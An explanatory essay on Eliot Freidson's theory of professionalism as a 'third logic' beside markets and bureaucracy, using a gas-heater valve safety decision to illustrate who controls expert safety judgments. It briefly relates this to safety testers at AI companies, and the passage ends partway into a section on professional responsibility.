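# Professionalism as a third logic: professional control of work and the independence of safety judgments in AI companies

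## What are the three ways of controlling expert work?

The American sociologist Eliot Freidson (1923–2005) described three ways to control expert work. Under market control, customers decide through their purchases what work experts do and which experts do it. Under managerial control, or bureaucracy, superiors in a hierarchy assign, direct and evaluate the work. Under professional control, or professionalism, the members of an occupation decide who may do its work, how they do it and how to judge the results.

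Freidson taught sociology at New York University and later at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and made his name with *Profession of Medicine* (1970), a study of doctors. His last book, *Professionalism* (2001), is subtitled "The Third Logic". According to UCSF's obituary, *Sociology Pioneer Dies at 82* (2006), he wanted professionalism to stand as a model of its own beside the other two logics, Adam Smith's free market and Max Weber's bureaucracy.

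### One decision under three kinds of control

Suppose a company has ten thousand gas heaters ready to ship, and one of its test engineers suspects that a valve sometimes sticks open. The evidence is thin, with only a handful of failures in a few hundred trials, some of them under harsher conditions than a heater would face in a home. If the company holds the heaters back, it will miss the winter sales season. Whether they may ship is a safety judgment, meaning an expert's decision on whether something is safe enough to build, release or keep running. Competent engineers could disagree about it, and the form of control over their work determines whose decision counts.

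If customers are in control, the heaters go on sale and buyers decide. In the market logic that Kruse, Ligtenberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *How the logics of the market, bureaucracy, professionalism and care are reconciled*, buyers know best what they want and need no specialist to choose for them, and sellers keep quality up because a drop would drive buyers away. That works tolerably well for a noisy fan, but nobody in a shop can see a valve that sticks once in a hundred times. The household finds out after the fire, which can also harm neighbors who never bought a heater. Markets are also poor at paying for the knowledge needed to find such faults. Adler and Kwon (2007), in *Community, Market, and Hierarchy in the Evolving Organization of Professional Work*, note that written-down knowledge is partly a public good, which markets do not handle well. A company that pays for thorough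 valve tests may hand its findings to rivals who paid nothing.

If managers are in control, the engineer sends a report to a head of product, who weighs it against the delivery date, the budget and the company's procedures. The advantages are that one person is answerable and every batch of heaters faces the same rules. But some of what the engineer knows, such as which of the failed trials to take seriously, is hard to pass up a chain of command. Adler and Kwon argue that hierarchies generally cope badly with this kind of tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't fully write down. Kruse and colleagues describe bureaucratic reasoning as putting process before outcomes, so a heater that passes an out-of-date checklist ships. The head of product is probably also responsible for the sales target, and a bonus that depends on December's results would make it hard for even an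 honest manager to be receptive to bad news about a valve.

If the occupation is in control, the heaters stay in the warehouse until a qualified gas-safety engineer signs for them, applying standards that other gas-safety engineers wrote. Neither a customer's eagerness nor a manager's deadline is a reason to sign, and other engineers judge afterwards whether the signature was sound. This can suit even the company, because outsiders have little reason to believe a safety report that the boss could have dictated. *Branding Report Professions*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that expert reports in general have value only if the experts can credibly commit to putting their profession's norms above the wishes of bosses and customers. The drawback, it predicts, is that experts who have to commit in this way will drift toward standard, mechanical methods and away from ones that fit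 the case at hand.

Professional control can fail in worse ways than rigidity. Adler and Kwon think the main weakness of a community of peers is that it can become closed to outsiders, and engineers who answer only to each other may go easy on a colleague who signed too fast. In *Professional Occupations and Organizations*, Muzio, Aulakh and Kirkpatrick cite the inquiry into children's deaths at Bristol Royal Infirmary, an English hospital, and the scandal at the American company Enron, where professional advisers who should in theory have prevented the misconduct at best went along with it. So professional control does not guarantee a correct decision about the valve. It reduces the influence of whoever profits from shipping, but it introduces another source of error.

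### What Freidson meant by a logic and an ideal type

In Freidson's account, each form of control requires its own kinds of knowledge, organization, career, education and ideology, and its "logic" is the way these fit together. Kruse and colleagues, who borrow his three logics, define the word as the rationale behind a practice. The parts of a logic affect each other. Suppose the heater company gives its engineers a code of conduct but leaves their promotions with the head of product. The code is one piece of professional control, but managers still control the engineers' careers, so the engineers would probably win few arguments by citing the code.

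All three logics are ideal types, a device Freidson took from Weber. An ideal type is a deliberately pure model of an institution, not a statistical average, and researchers compare real cases with it. "Ideal" here refers to ideas and doesn't imply approval, so a sociologist can build an ideal type of something dreadful. Freidson's description of a world in which experts run their own work without orders from managers or pressure from customers is a model of this kind, though he also thought well of professionalism and defended it against its critics.

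Real workplaces mix the types. Adler and Kwon observe that doctors in American medical groups mostly decide things among themselves as colleagues, but their pay depends on billings and profit shares, and someone with authority assigns part of the work. Kruse and colleagues interviewed managers, care workers, residents and families at three for-profit nursing homes in the Netherlands and found that the mix varied even within one home. The surroundings and conditions were especially commercial, while care workers had room to use their judgment about each resident. The researchers added a fourth logic, of care, because they thought Freidson's three missed the relationship between caregivers and the people they care for. His list is perhaps best used as a set of reference points that may be incomplete. For the heaters, the important question is which logic prevails when the customer, the manager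 and the engineer disagree.

### Occupation, craft and profession

People use the word "profession" loosely, and some scholars have concluded that it indicates only prestige. In *Theory and the Professions*, Freidson (1989) called that position tenable but impoverishing, because it ignores real differences in knowledge, training and organization. He began by treating professions like all other occupations, as productive work by which people earn a living in the labor market. One can sort occupations by how they relate to that market, by the kind of work their members do, or by who controls the work. Freidson chose control, though he admitted that any such choice is arbitrary.

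On this approach, a profession is an occupation whose members control recruitment, training and their own work. *Same same but different* (Salloch, 2016) quotes a short definition from the 2001 book, in which professionalism is a set of institutions that allow the members of an occupation "to make a living while controlling their own work".

The historic crafts fit that description too, so Freidson also distinguished professions from crafts by the kind of knowledge involved. Both require discretion, the freedom to use one's own judgment, unlike work that people regard as unskilled. But professional work is also supposed to require formal, abstract theory, which changes where people learn it. A traditional gas fitter learns on the job from other fitters, mostly by practice, while an engineer studies thermodynamics at a university, taught by other engineers, and later gains further skill at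 work.

Universities help a profession produce its own innovations, because full-time teachers don't have to make a living from practice and so have time for research. Freidson thought this gave professions an advantage over crafts, which must constantly defend their work against substitutes that outsiders invent. For example, an engineering profession with its own laboratories has a good chance of inventing a better way to detect sticking valves, while the fitters are more likely to learn about it from a manual.

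Control by an occupation also differs from control by a firm's whole workforce. If everyone at the heater company, from the accountants to the drivers, voted on whether to ship, that would be what Freidson called collective worker control. The workers would control the overall organization of the work, but specialists would not control their own specialized tasks. Occupational control is narrower, so the engineers decide about the valve but have no special say over prices or the site of the next factory. The difference matters for safety judgments because a staff vote could overrule the engineer just as a manager could, and the drivers and accountants have winter wages at stake.

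Muzio and colleagues observe that managers also call on staff to be "professional" to win commitment and keep control. A company can praise its engineers' professionalism even when the head of product makes all the decisions.

### Credentials, licenses, codes of ethics and jurisdiction

To keep control of its work, an occupation needs a recognized right to perform particular tasks and exclude others from them, which sociologists call a jurisdiction. Freidson thought a nearly exclusive jurisdiction was essential because nobody would undertake long training for a job open to anyone. Full control also requires a rule or firm custom that only members of the occupation may supervise and evaluate the work. An engineer who has the sole right to test valves still lacks full control if a sales manager evaluates the testing.

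A credential is proof that a person has a certain level of skill or knowledge, and people usually need one to enter a jurisdiction. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics distinguishes certifications, which non-governmental bodies issue, from licenses, which government agencies award and which carry legal authority to work in an occupation. The encyclopedia article *Medical Personnel* attributes much of the medical profession's strength to a legal monopoly over practice, which works through the privilege of admitting patients to hospitals and the right to prescribe drugs and order laboratory tests. The state grants this monopoly, and in the United States it has largely let the profession's private associations decide how to use it.

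Most American managers and professionals have no license of this kind, so nobody can threaten to take one away, and no law stops an unlicensed person from replacing them. According to the bureau's table *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2024 annual averages*, 21.6% of employed Americans have a license. Among people in management, professional and related occupations, 30.5% have one, and about two-thirds have neither a license nor a certification (a university degree by itself counts as neither).

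A code of ethics is an occupation's written rules for its members' conduct. Freidson saw it as a way to show the public that the occupation worries about abuse of its privileges, and to provide guidelines for judging and disciplining members. But he wrote that professions rarely if ever perform as well as they claim to. Some codes are enforced, though. Salloch describes how 17 regional chambers of physicians in Germany enforce professional law on their own members and can reprimand or fine them.

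Salloch also argues that an occupation's code can reach too far. She thinks doctors' organizations did this in German professional law on assisted suicide, by ruling on a moral question that medical knowledge cannot settle and that should be decided democratically. The same objection applies to the heaters. Engineers should estimate how often the valve will stick, but how much fire risk a household should bear for a cheaper heater is only partly an engineering question. Most safety judgments involve both kinds of question, and an occupation has a strong claim to estimate the risk but a much weaker claim to decide how much risk is acceptable.

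### Most experts now have an employer

In 1989, salaried practice was already far more common than solo practice in most professions, and Freidson considered the still-popular image of a doctor or lawyer working alone in an office a poor guide to professional work. In 2025, about 32.5 million people worked full time for wages or salaries in American professional and related occupations, excluding the self-employed, according to FRED's *Employed full time*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

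Even medicine has moved this way. *Smaller share of doctors in private practice than ever before* (Garvey, 2025) reports American Medical Association (AMA) survey results showing that the share of physicians working in practices wholly owned by physicians fell from 60.1% in 2012 to 42.2% in 2024. The share in hospital-owned practices rose from 23.4% to 34.5% over the same period. In 2024, 6.5% of physicians worked in practices owned by private equity firms. These figures measure who owns the practice, not how many doctors are employees, since a doctor can be employed by other doctors. The AMA found that the share of physicians who were employees rose from 41.8% in 2012 to 49.7% in 2022. Among those under 45, only 31.7% were self-employed.

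This matters most in what Muzio and colleagues call "heteronomous" organizations, where professionals work inside a wider bureaucracy and under outside control, as in a public hospital or a specialist department of a large corporation. In an "autonomous" organization, such as a law or accounting firm, the professionals own or control the core assets. The heater engineer works in a heteronomous organization, and so do the staff who test models for safety at an AI company.

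A salary does not by itself end an expert's independence. Adler and Kwon cite evidence that professionals typically keep more autonomy than other employees. Self-employment never guaranteed independence either. Freidson drew on a study of Chicago lawyers by John Heinz and Edward Laumann, who found that lawyers in the large, prestigious firms that served corporations had less power over their clients than neighborhood lawyers had over theirs. Clients make many of the decisions when they are few, well organized and rich, while the professional makes most of them when clients are numerous and scattered. An employer closely resembles the extreme case, a single client who provides all of the expert's income and can also assign the work to somebody else.

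The engineer says the heaters should stay, but the head of product at the same company wants them on the trucks by Friday. Can the standards of the engineer's occupation govern a decision that the employer wants made differently? Freidson ended his 2001 book with a similar worry. He thought the attacks on professions in his day threatened their institutional privileges less than their members' independence to refuse when others want to use their knowledge purely for profit and efficiency. On that view, an engineer could keep the degree, the title and the good salary and still have no say over the valve.

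## What did Freidson say professional control depends on?

Freidson thought professional control depended on five things, and that an occupation with only some of them would have trouble keeping even those. The members do work that requires discretion and formal knowledge. They have exclusive jurisdiction over that work, a sheltered labor market in which to sell it, and control over training. They also share an ideology that justifies this arrangement and puts good work above gain. *Professionalism, the Third Logic* (Freidson, 2001) gives each of these a chapter, then turns to what Freidson called contingencies, such as the policies of a particular state, which make real professions stronger or weaker than the model.

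### Knowledge that customers and managers lack

Freidson's model starts from a claim about the work itself. *Professionalism Is Redemption* (Terrell, 2025) quotes the 2001 book as saying that professional work is too specialized for people without the training and experience, and "cannot be standardized, rationalized, or commodified". Kruse and colleagues call these the two beliefs on which professionalism rests, and "beliefs" is a good word because the claim protects an occupation only as long as other people accept it. For the gas heaters, the claim would be that only someone with an engineer's theory and experience can tell which failed valve trials matter, and that no checklist could do the job.

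Under market control, the buyer's everyday knowledge takes the place of the expert's. Under managerial control, managers break the work into written steps that people with less training can follow. According to Freidson, they justify this by claiming that their general knowledge is superior to specialized knowledge because it can organize specialists efficiently. But standard steps don't always save effort. *Health‐care professionals’ experiences of patient participation among older patients in intermediate care* notes that staff who rehabilitate older patients need discretion to fit the program to the person.

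The rest of the model largely depends on people believing the claim about knowledge. Once a technician with a two-page procedure can clear a valve as reliably as an engineer, it is hard to explain why only engineers may do it. From the 1970s on, the sociologist Marie Haug argued that something like this was happening to doctors, partly because computers could help assess symptoms and better-educated patients found medicine less mysterious. Wolinsky (1988), in *The Professional Dominance Perspective, Revisited*, records Freidson's reply that new knowledge keeps replacing what a profession loses to outsiders, and that its members decide what goes into the computers and are the ones equipped to interpret what comes out. That may well have been true of medicine in 1984, when Freidson wrote it. But it depends on a profession producing knowledge faster than other people or their machines can take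 it over, which the model doesn't guarantee.

### A protected task and a protected living

Many workers have discretion without belonging to a profession. Wolinsky, summarizing Freidson's early work, cites cab drivers and lighthouse workers, who run their own working day because nobody is interested enough to interfere. A profession's autonomy is different because exclusive jurisdiction makes it a right, which formal institutions defend against outside competition and direction. A test engineer whom managers have left alone for years may have only the same freedom as the lighthouse worker, and could lose it once sales depend on a test result.

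Where occupations have no jurisdictions, customers or managers divide up the work. In a market, customers hire whomever they like, and the boundaries between occupations move with demand. In a bureaucracy, managers write the job descriptions and can rewrite them. So if the heater engineers lost their jurisdiction, the head of product could move the sign-off to the production department without having to win the argument about the valve.

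A labor-market shelter protects an occupation from open competition for jobs by reserving them for holders of a credential the occupation controls. In a free market, anyone may bid for the work. Vogd warns that only the market could then settle the competition between practitioners, which could easily corrupt the work. The heater engineers would compete with people willing to sign faster and for less money. In a bureaucracy, workers can also have security, but it comes from their employer, typically through a ladder of promotions inside one firm. This protects them from outside competitors but makes them more dependent on their superiors.

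Freidson cared more about the security of a professional's income than its size. The legal scholar Richard Abel, following the sociologist Magali Larson, had treated control over the number of competing professionals as the key to the subject, which emphasizes how much members earn. For Freidson, security comes from restricting the right to work and to supervise to people with the credential, however many there are. On this view, a profession can have a shelter even if it is crowded and modestly paid, but an occupation that anyone may enter doesn't have one, even if it pays very well.

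Freidson's model protects an occupation's hold on a job much better than it protects any one member's. He noted that people inside the shelter may still have to compete with each other for the more desirable positions. A company that can't replace its engineer with a salesperson can still look for another engineer who has the same credential and fewer doubts about the valve.

### Training and ideology

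In Freidson's model, workers need a credential to enter a labor market shelter. Members of the occupation teach the recruits, and an agent accepted by the occupation certifies that they have finished an approved course. As a result, people who will later work for rival companies learn the same standards, from teachers who don't answer to any of those companies.

In a pure market, people would learn whatever sold, with about as much theory as customers were willing to pay for. An employer would teach its own procedures. If the heater company trained all its own testers, they might become very good with the company's test rig, but they would be badly placed to say that its pass mark was too low because they had never learned another one. Their certificates would also be worth little to other employers. Freidson described managers' training, by contrast, as an advanced but general education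 that equips them to lead specialists.

Freidson defended the exclusion that professional control involves. According to *Professionalism, the Third Logic* (2023), a blog summary of the book's last two chapters, he argued that disciplines cannot exist without social closure, Weber's term for a group's practice of keeping outsiders from its opportunities. He also argued that a degree of monopoly makes a discipline's knowledge and skill less likely to be diluted. This justifies some protection but doesn't establish how much, and a real profession may well have more than its discipline needs.

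The fifth part, ideology, also has a counterpart in each of the other logics. In passages Terrell quotes, Freidson called consumerism "populist generalism" and managerialism "elite generalism". Consumerists think ordinary people can judge for themselves, and managerialists think leaders with a broad education should direct both consumers and specialists. Professionals defend specialization and claim to care more about doing the work well than about what it pays or how cheaply it could be done. Salloch adds that in the ideal type, experts do good work for their own satisfaction and thereby serve consumers and managers too.

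The ideology gives members a reason to act against their own financial interest and gives outsiders a reason to tolerate the monopoly. Without it, the other four parts would amount to a cartel. The heater engineers would still control who signs, but no shared belief would discourage them from selling quick signatures at a high price.

### Why the parts need each other

The parts depend on one another in a loop. An occupation can keep control of training only if its graduates can make a living, and for that it needs a shelter. A shelter is of little use unless the occupation has tasks of its own to reserve. Other people will respect its claim to those tasks only if they believe in its knowledge, and it keeps that knowledge up to date largely through its schools. Professional control is therefore hard to build one part at a time, because each part is weak until the others are in place.

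Freidson was especially firm that ideology and income are linked. Many people distinguish professions from other occupations by their dedication to public service. In 1989, Freidson called it "almost meaningless" to invoke serving the common good without also specifying the conditions that make this possible, such as a reasonably secure income.

Two equally conscientious engineers may both believe that public safety comes first. If one has a credential that a dozen companies recognize, and the other has a large mortgage and knows only one company's test rig, the second would lose far more by refusing to sign. A course in ethics wouldn't change that. If the second engineer signs and the first doesn't, we shouldn't conclude much about their characters.

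Freidson claimed that security makes public service possible, but he had seen too much of the medical profession to think that secure professionals were likely to provide it.

### Where the power comes from

Customers and executives generally want to use whomever they please for a task and judge the results by their own criteria. Professional control takes that freedom away, so an occupation needs power to establish it. Freidson pointed out that almost no occupation has any, and listed the military, the police and some criminal vocations as exceptions. The rest have only knowledge and skill, which influence other people only if those people value them. An occupation that wants protection therefore has to persuade someone with power, most often the state, to grant it.

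Scattered individuals can't negotiate with a government, so the occupation first has to organize. In the United States this usually means forming a private association, whose leaders speak for the whole occupation, including people who never joined. The leaders argue that the work is unusually valuable, and dangerous in the hands of amateurs. They also argue that it is too complex for lay people to evaluate, so customers couldn't protect themselves by shopping around. Finally, they have to explain why the occupation won't abuse a monopoly. Freidson wrote that professions once offered their recruits' family, ethnic origin, religion, class, gender and race as proof of good character. More recently they have pointed to tests of competence and to training in ethics.

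Wolinsky divides the process into two stages. In the first, an occupation shows that it does reliable and valuable work, helped by educational requirements, a code of ethics, some peer review and other things it can mostly set up by itself. Many occupations get this far. The second stage is a legal grant of autonomy, which no occupation can give itself. Wolinsky writes that there is a general consensus that American medicine received its grant around 1910. In 1910, the Flexner report documented a gap between what medicine knew and what doctors practiced. Organized medicine, led by the American Medical Association, obtained broad powers over health care in return for a promise to fix the problem.

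The outcome of the second stage depends on whether the public believes that the occupation is devoted to service. Wolinsky says that on Freidson's theory, it makes no difference whether this belief is true. A legal monopoly therefore shows that an occupation was once persuasive, but it is only weak evidence that its members deserve trust today.

The state grants the protection and can withdraw it. Freidson thought public disappointment weakens professions, but slowly, because professionals have high social standing, governments are cautious, the evidence of failure is usually ambiguous, and people in large societies rely on credentials to judge who can do complex work. He found that sweeping changes had come only after revolutions, and even then professions regained their privileges in virtually every case.

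This protection helps an expert with a difficult employer, because the employer did not grant it and can't easily cancel it. It helps much less if the government itself wants the unsafe thing to go ahead.

### Powerful clients and weak professionals

An occupation with all five parts can still lose control of its work to its clients. Heinz and Laumann's study of Chicago lawyers found that corporate lawyers, despite their prestige, had less power over their clients than neighborhood lawyers did.

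Both groups belonged to the same licensed profession, so the five parts can't explain the difference. Freidson attributed it to their clients. A large firm can't risk losing a corporate client, while a neighborhood lawyer can lose one divorce client with little harm to the practice. Pay and prestige are therefore poor and perhaps misleading measures of professional control, since the clients who can pay the most also have the most power to insist on what they want.

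Freidson suggested that some of the "commercialism" in the professions comes from giving in to what clients demand, though critics tend to assume that greedy practitioners invented it. He thought much of the pressure in medicine came from the third parties that had taken over paying patients' bills and had deliberately designed their payment rules to exploit commercial motives.

The paradox matters more for some professions than for others. Freidson wrote that most doctors serve individual clients, while most engineers serve institutions and organizations. An engineer may therefore be in the same position as a corporate lawyer, but without the lawyer's license or fees.

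The evidence here is fairly thin. The study covered lawyers in one American city and measured their power over clients. Freidson inferred that the corporate lawyers also had less freedom in how they practiced, and he marked this inference with the word "presumably". In the same article he complained that for every profession, information about how members actually work was by far the weakest kind available, and that much of the interpretation came from professionals with an interest in the answer. He wanted outsiders to observe the work directly.

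### From critic to defender

Freidson's later defense of professional monopolies may have surprised readers who knew his early work. When he began writing about doctors, many sociologists largely accepted professions' own description of themselves as occupations with long, theoretical training and a special devotion to service. According to *The Changing Character of the Medical Profession*, Freidson asked how long and how theoretical the training had to be, and how anyone could measure the difference between a doctor's service orientation and a waiter's. He concluded that medicine was set apart by its dominance over its sphere of work, since doctors directed and evaluated nurses and technicians while nobody outside medicine did the same to them.

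Freidson's *Profession of Medicine* (1970) argued that this position was bad for doctors' judgment, because an occupation that nobody else can check comes to believe its own claims. In a passage that Wolinsky quotes, he wrote that medicine's autonomy had led to "insularity and a mistaken arrogance about its mission in the world". He blamed the profession's structure rather than the kind of people it attracted, so replacing the doctors with better ones would not have solved the problem. One reviewer took him to be wondering whether expertise was becoming a mask for privilege and power.

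In the 1980s Freidson answered a different kind of critic, the sociologist John McKinlay, who argued that doctors were turning into ordinary workers as corporations came to employ them and to own their tools and buildings. According to Wolinsky, Freidson replied that individual doctors might be losing autonomy but the profession was not, because the doctors who now took orders took them from other doctors. He argued that medicine was dividing into layers, which changed the position of rank-and-file doctors the most but left the profession's standing toward other occupations the same.

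Wolinsky concludes that Freidson conceded nothing to his critics. But in 1985 Freidson did defend his theory by distinguishing a profession's collective privileges from its members' control over their own work. A profession can keep all of those privileges while many of its members lose that control. The distinction is little comfort to an engineer at the heater company, who still has to sign even if the order comes from a chief engineer.

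By 2001 his emphasis had changed, and Vogd remarks on the contrast between his earlier criticism of professional dominance and his work on the third logic. Part of the reason is probably that medicine had changed too. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, doctors' authority over their working conditions seemed immune to challenge in the 1970s, and nobody was asking whether they needed more autonomy to uphold ethical standards. Doctors were the obvious danger when they answered to no one, but once insurers, hospital chains and government payers had gained a large say in medical work, it made sense to ask what professional control had been protecting.

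The two positions are compatible. In 1970 Freidson described what goes wrong when an occupation controls its own work without any check. In 2001 he compared that kind of control with the two main alternatives and thought giving it up would be a serious loss. He remained a qualified defender of professional control. According to the blog summary of the 2001 book, he called for stronger professional ethics as well as the restoration of credentials.

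### The soul of professionalism

In his last chapter, "The Soul of Professionalism", Freidson wrote that the professions' most important problem was "neither economic nor structural but cultural and ideological" (p. 213, quoted in Terrell). He thought the greatest risk was to their freedom to set the agenda for developing their discipline and to take responsibility for how people use it.

Freidson worried less about privileges such as licenses and protected titles, because he thought both capital and the state found professional institutions too useful to discard. A heater company, for example, may be glad to have a licensed engineer's name on its safety certificates because it reassures insurers and shops. The license also saves the company from having to test applicants itself. But the company can fully support the licensing system and still choose which tests the engineer runs and how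 long they last.

The ethical independence he feared for includes more than the right to refuse a particular order. According to the publisher's summary of the 2001 book, professionals should be free to resist the use of knowledge to maximize profit and efficiency "without also providing its benefits to all in ...". So he thought a profession owes something to people who are neither its clients nor its employers. The heater engineer has a duty to the household that buys the heater, and arguably also to the household that can't afford a safe one.

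The freedom to set the agenda is easy to overlook because losing it causes no open conflict. If heater companies paid for all research on valves, engineers might learn a lot about making valves cheaper and very little about why they stick. The engineers would then have less to say about safety, even though no one had overruled them or asked them for a false signature.

Freidson's own earlier work gives reason to doubt his ranking. Terrell, a physician, takes from Freidson the lesson that medicine should define itself by its virtues and by service to patients as well as by its expertise. That lesson fits a mainly cultural problem, but it fits badly with Freidson's remark that talk of service means little without the conditions that make it possible. It also fits badly with the case of the Chicago lawyers, who were weak because of the size of their clients, not because they lacked professional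 culture. A better reading may be that the five parts give professionals the means to refuse, but that professionals also need to believe refusing is part of the job. When one client supplies a professional's whole income, as an employer does, both the means and the belief come under pressure.

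## Is professionalism really separate from markets and management?

Many sociologists doubt that Freidson's three logics are separate in practice. *A manager in the minds of doctors* (2013), a comparison of European hospitals, argues that setting professionalism against management leaves no room for mixed arrangements and underestimates how much professions can change things. If so, it may be a mistake to ask whether the engineer or the head of product controls the heaters, because in most companies they share control with the customers.

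### Trust, prices and authority

Adler and Kwon use nearly the same three-way division as Freidson, but they define it by how people coordinate their work. Hierarchies rely on authority, markets on price and communities on trust. They argue that professional work rests mainly on trust, among peers and between professionals and clients, partly because of the tasks involved. When the right steps differ from case to case and outsiders can't easily judge the result, managers' instructions and customers' choices both work badly. The remaining option is to control who may do the work by requiring long, standardized training. Other people then have to trust whoever passes.

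But trust is never enough on its own. In 2007, when Adler and Kwon were writing, the most common kind of American hospital had two halves. In one, administrators and support staff had ordinary bosses, and nurses worked under several layers of managers who were also nurses. In the other were the doctors, most of whom weren't hospital employees. They had "privileges", the right to use the hospital's facilities and staff, often at several hospitals at once, and they decided clinical policy through their own committees.

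Specialization makes it harder for professionals to rely on trust alone. Adler and Kwon report that the number of American medical board specialties had tripled since the mid-1960s. California licensed 16 health care occupations in 1969 and over 40 in the 1990s. When a dozen specialists each handle part of a case, somebody has to coordinate them. A hospital can do this with more supervision, financial incentives or teamwork, but all three reduce the individual doctor's freedom.

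In a later article, *Perspective—Professional Work*, Adler, Kwon and Heckscher (2008) argued that markets, hierarchies and community are all gaining influence in professional work. They also argued that community is slowly changing from a closed craft guild into something more collaborative, though they called this change difficult and its outcome uncertain. Evetts, in *Professions in Turbulent Times* (2018), takes from their work the example that market pressure often leads organizations to set up multidisciplinary teams, which are a form of community. On this view, one of the three logics can gain influence without another losing it.

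Freidson himself called the pure forms "pipe-dreams", so he had an answer to the charge that real institutions are mixed. In *‘It’s complicated’* (Alvehus, Avnoon and Oliver, 2021), Johan Alvehus of Lund University defends him on this point. An ideal type follows from its assumptions, so it doesn't change just because workplaces do. A hospital with bosses and bills doesn't refute the logic of professionalism, just as a rough road doesn't refute the physics of frictionless surfaces. This is correct, but if no workplace could ever count against the model, nobody can use it to predict how often an occupation's standards will prevail.

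A better answer is that coordinating work is different from having the final say over it.

The heater company could rely more on trust, prices and authority all at once. The engineer might join a weekly meeting with sales and production where they all listen to and learn from one another. But if they still disagree afterward, somebody has to decide whether the heaters ship on Friday. Adler and his colleagues are probably right about how experts work together on an ordinary day, but Freidson's question still needs an answer when people disagree.

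Adler and Kwon also cite a classification by the sociologist Mike Reed that is discouraging for salaried experts. Doctors, architects and lawyers coordinate mainly through collegial relations. Managers, technicians and salaried engineers, a group that includes both the head of product and the heater engineer, rely more on hierarchy. Consultants and computer analysts rely more on a network of market relations. The less an occupation relies on collegial relations, the more trouble it has claiming professional status.

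### Professionalism that comes from the employer

A different problem is that managers also appeal to professionalism. Evetts finds such appeals in mission statements, training manuals and recruitment campaigns, including an army's invitation to "join the professionals". She distinguishes professionalism "from within", which an occupation uses to build its identity and bargain with the state, from professionalism "from above", which employers and managers impose. She thinks that in most contemporary service occupations it comes from above.

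Staff often welcome it anyway, because they associate the word with dedicated service and the freedom to make decisions, and it seems to offer a way to improve the occupation's status and pay. But according to Evetts, managers control them instead, setting targets and defining how they should deal with clients. She cites Valérie Fournier's study of a large privatized service company, where employees learned the "appropriate" way to behave from talk of professionalism, which let the company govern their conduct from a distance. This can be cheaper than close supervision, because people who think of themselves as professionals supervise themselves.

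Since both sides use the same word, one has to look at who makes the decisions. Evetts's comparison of the two forms suggests several things to check:

- Who sets the priorities of the work, the practitioners or the organization?
- Do specialists discuss and agree on possible solutions, or does the organization define the range in advance?
- Does the code of ethics come from a professional institution or from the employer?
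- Who assesses whether someone is competent?

Suppose the heater company's handbook permits three responses to a failed valve trial, and stopping the shipment isn't one of them. The engineer's professionalism then comes largely from above, even if the handbook has a chapter on integrity. It would come from within if the company's engineers agreed on the responses themselves, using a code that an engineering institution wrote and could enforce.

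Checklists and targets don't by themselves show that professionalism is imposed from above. Evetts points out that national professional institutions exercise occupational control when they help governments write performance criteria and requirements for continuing training. Who wrote the checklist and who can change it matter more. So does what happens when an employee appeals to professionalism to refuse something. If "professional" always means staying late and never means holding back a shipment, the professionalism probably comes from above.

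Employer control can benefit professionals and their clients. Evetts credits personnel departments with replacing informal recommendations that favored a privileged few, and she thinks standard procedures are an important check on practitioners who underperform. But targets in teaching, medicine and policing have drawn attention away from tasks that are harder to measure. She acknowledges that nobody has established a causal link between these organizational changes and a decline in professional values.

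Her distinction weakens Freidson's theory less than it first seems to, because we need the idea of control by an occupation to say what the employer's version of professionalism lacks.

### Do professions lose protection when they open up?

Mirko Noordegraaf of Utrecht University argued more radically in 2020 that professionalism itself was changing from a "protective" to a "connective" form. *Protective and connective professionalism* (Noordegraaf and Brock, 2021) reproduces his comparison. In the protective form, an independent expert applies technical knowledge to a case and decides without interference, and people accept the decision because they trust the professional group. In the connective form, cases are more complex, and several people each hold part of the expertise and share the decision. Professionals have to maintain their authority in their dealings with clients and other stakeholders,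 often under critical scrutiny.

Noordegraaf had already argued in *Hybrid Professionalism and Beyond* that it had become normal to combine professional and managerial principles, such as autonomy with control and quality with efficiency. The 2020 article went further. *Professional Complexity and the Future Study of Professions* offers a reading in which professionalism would no longer be a distinctive mode of work, because little would remain of exclusive jurisdictions or of a logic separate from markets and bureaucracies.

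David Brock, who edited the journal that published the debate, looked for signs of the change in the research literature by comparing five articles published between 1957 and 1996 with five from 2013 to 2020. The older articles used words like "autonomy" and "independence" more often, while the newer ones made more use of words like "connect" and "relationship". Brock did not claim the difference was statistically significant, and ten articles are evidence only of how a few sociologists write. Professionals may have been just as connected in 1957, when fewer people were writing about it.

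Several critics thought they had been. *From protective to connective professionalism* (2020) replied that professionals have always been connected to other people and that the protective form has not disappeared. Alvehus went further, arguing that connection can be a new way of protecting a profession. He described two habits by which professionals keep their autonomy while appearing to give it up.

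He called one of them "functional ambiguity". Professional work is already uncertain, and professionals benefit from keeping some of that uncertainty, because outsiders can't control work they can't interpret. When managers introduce measurements, senior professionals often gain influence over what to measure and how to read the numbers. Alvehus cites a study of independent treatment centers in Britain, where elite doctors promoted "new" ways of working and partly adapted to outside pressure while defending their territory.

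The other habit is "opaque transparency", in which professionals provide a clear picture of their work that hides what they actually do. Consulting firms record their hours, but consultants systematically underreport them out of loyalty to project managers and concern for their own careers. Firms also sell models of organizational change with as many as 67 well-defined steps, but rarely follow them. Alvehus notes that if the steps worked as advertised, the client could follow them without the consultants.

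Amalya Oliver and Netta Avnoon, who wrote the other half of the reply, think protection and connection exist side by side. Hospital doctors now have to work in teams with other professions, but they have kept their long, exclusive training, their licenses and their associations. Oliver and Avnoon also describe a range of possible relationships between radiologists and data scientists. At one extreme, a single expert has both sets of skills, and at the other, each group rejects the other's knowledge. In between, radiologists might formally use an AI system while informally dismissing it.

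Noordegraaf conceded in 2021 that his article had been "quite binary", and he welcomed attempts to combine the two forms. He still held that professions don't produce their own standing, because whether people see them as legitimate depends on the outside world.

Alvehus is more convincing on whether professional autonomy survives, but the kind of autonomy he describes can harm safety as well as help it. Ambiguity that prevents a manager from interfering with the valve tests also prevents an inspector from checking them, and an engineer whom nobody can check presents the same problem that Freidson found in medicine in 1970. Many of Alvehus's examples also come from accounting, law and consulting firms, where senior professionals often own the business. An engineer in one department of a manufacturer has much less control over how the head of product interprets the numbers.

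### From public trustee to hired expert

The objections so far concern who controls professional work. In *Professional Responsibility in an Age of Experts and Large Organizations*, Brint asks whether professionals still believe they have a public duty. The question matters because Freidson's model includes an ideology that puts good work above gain.

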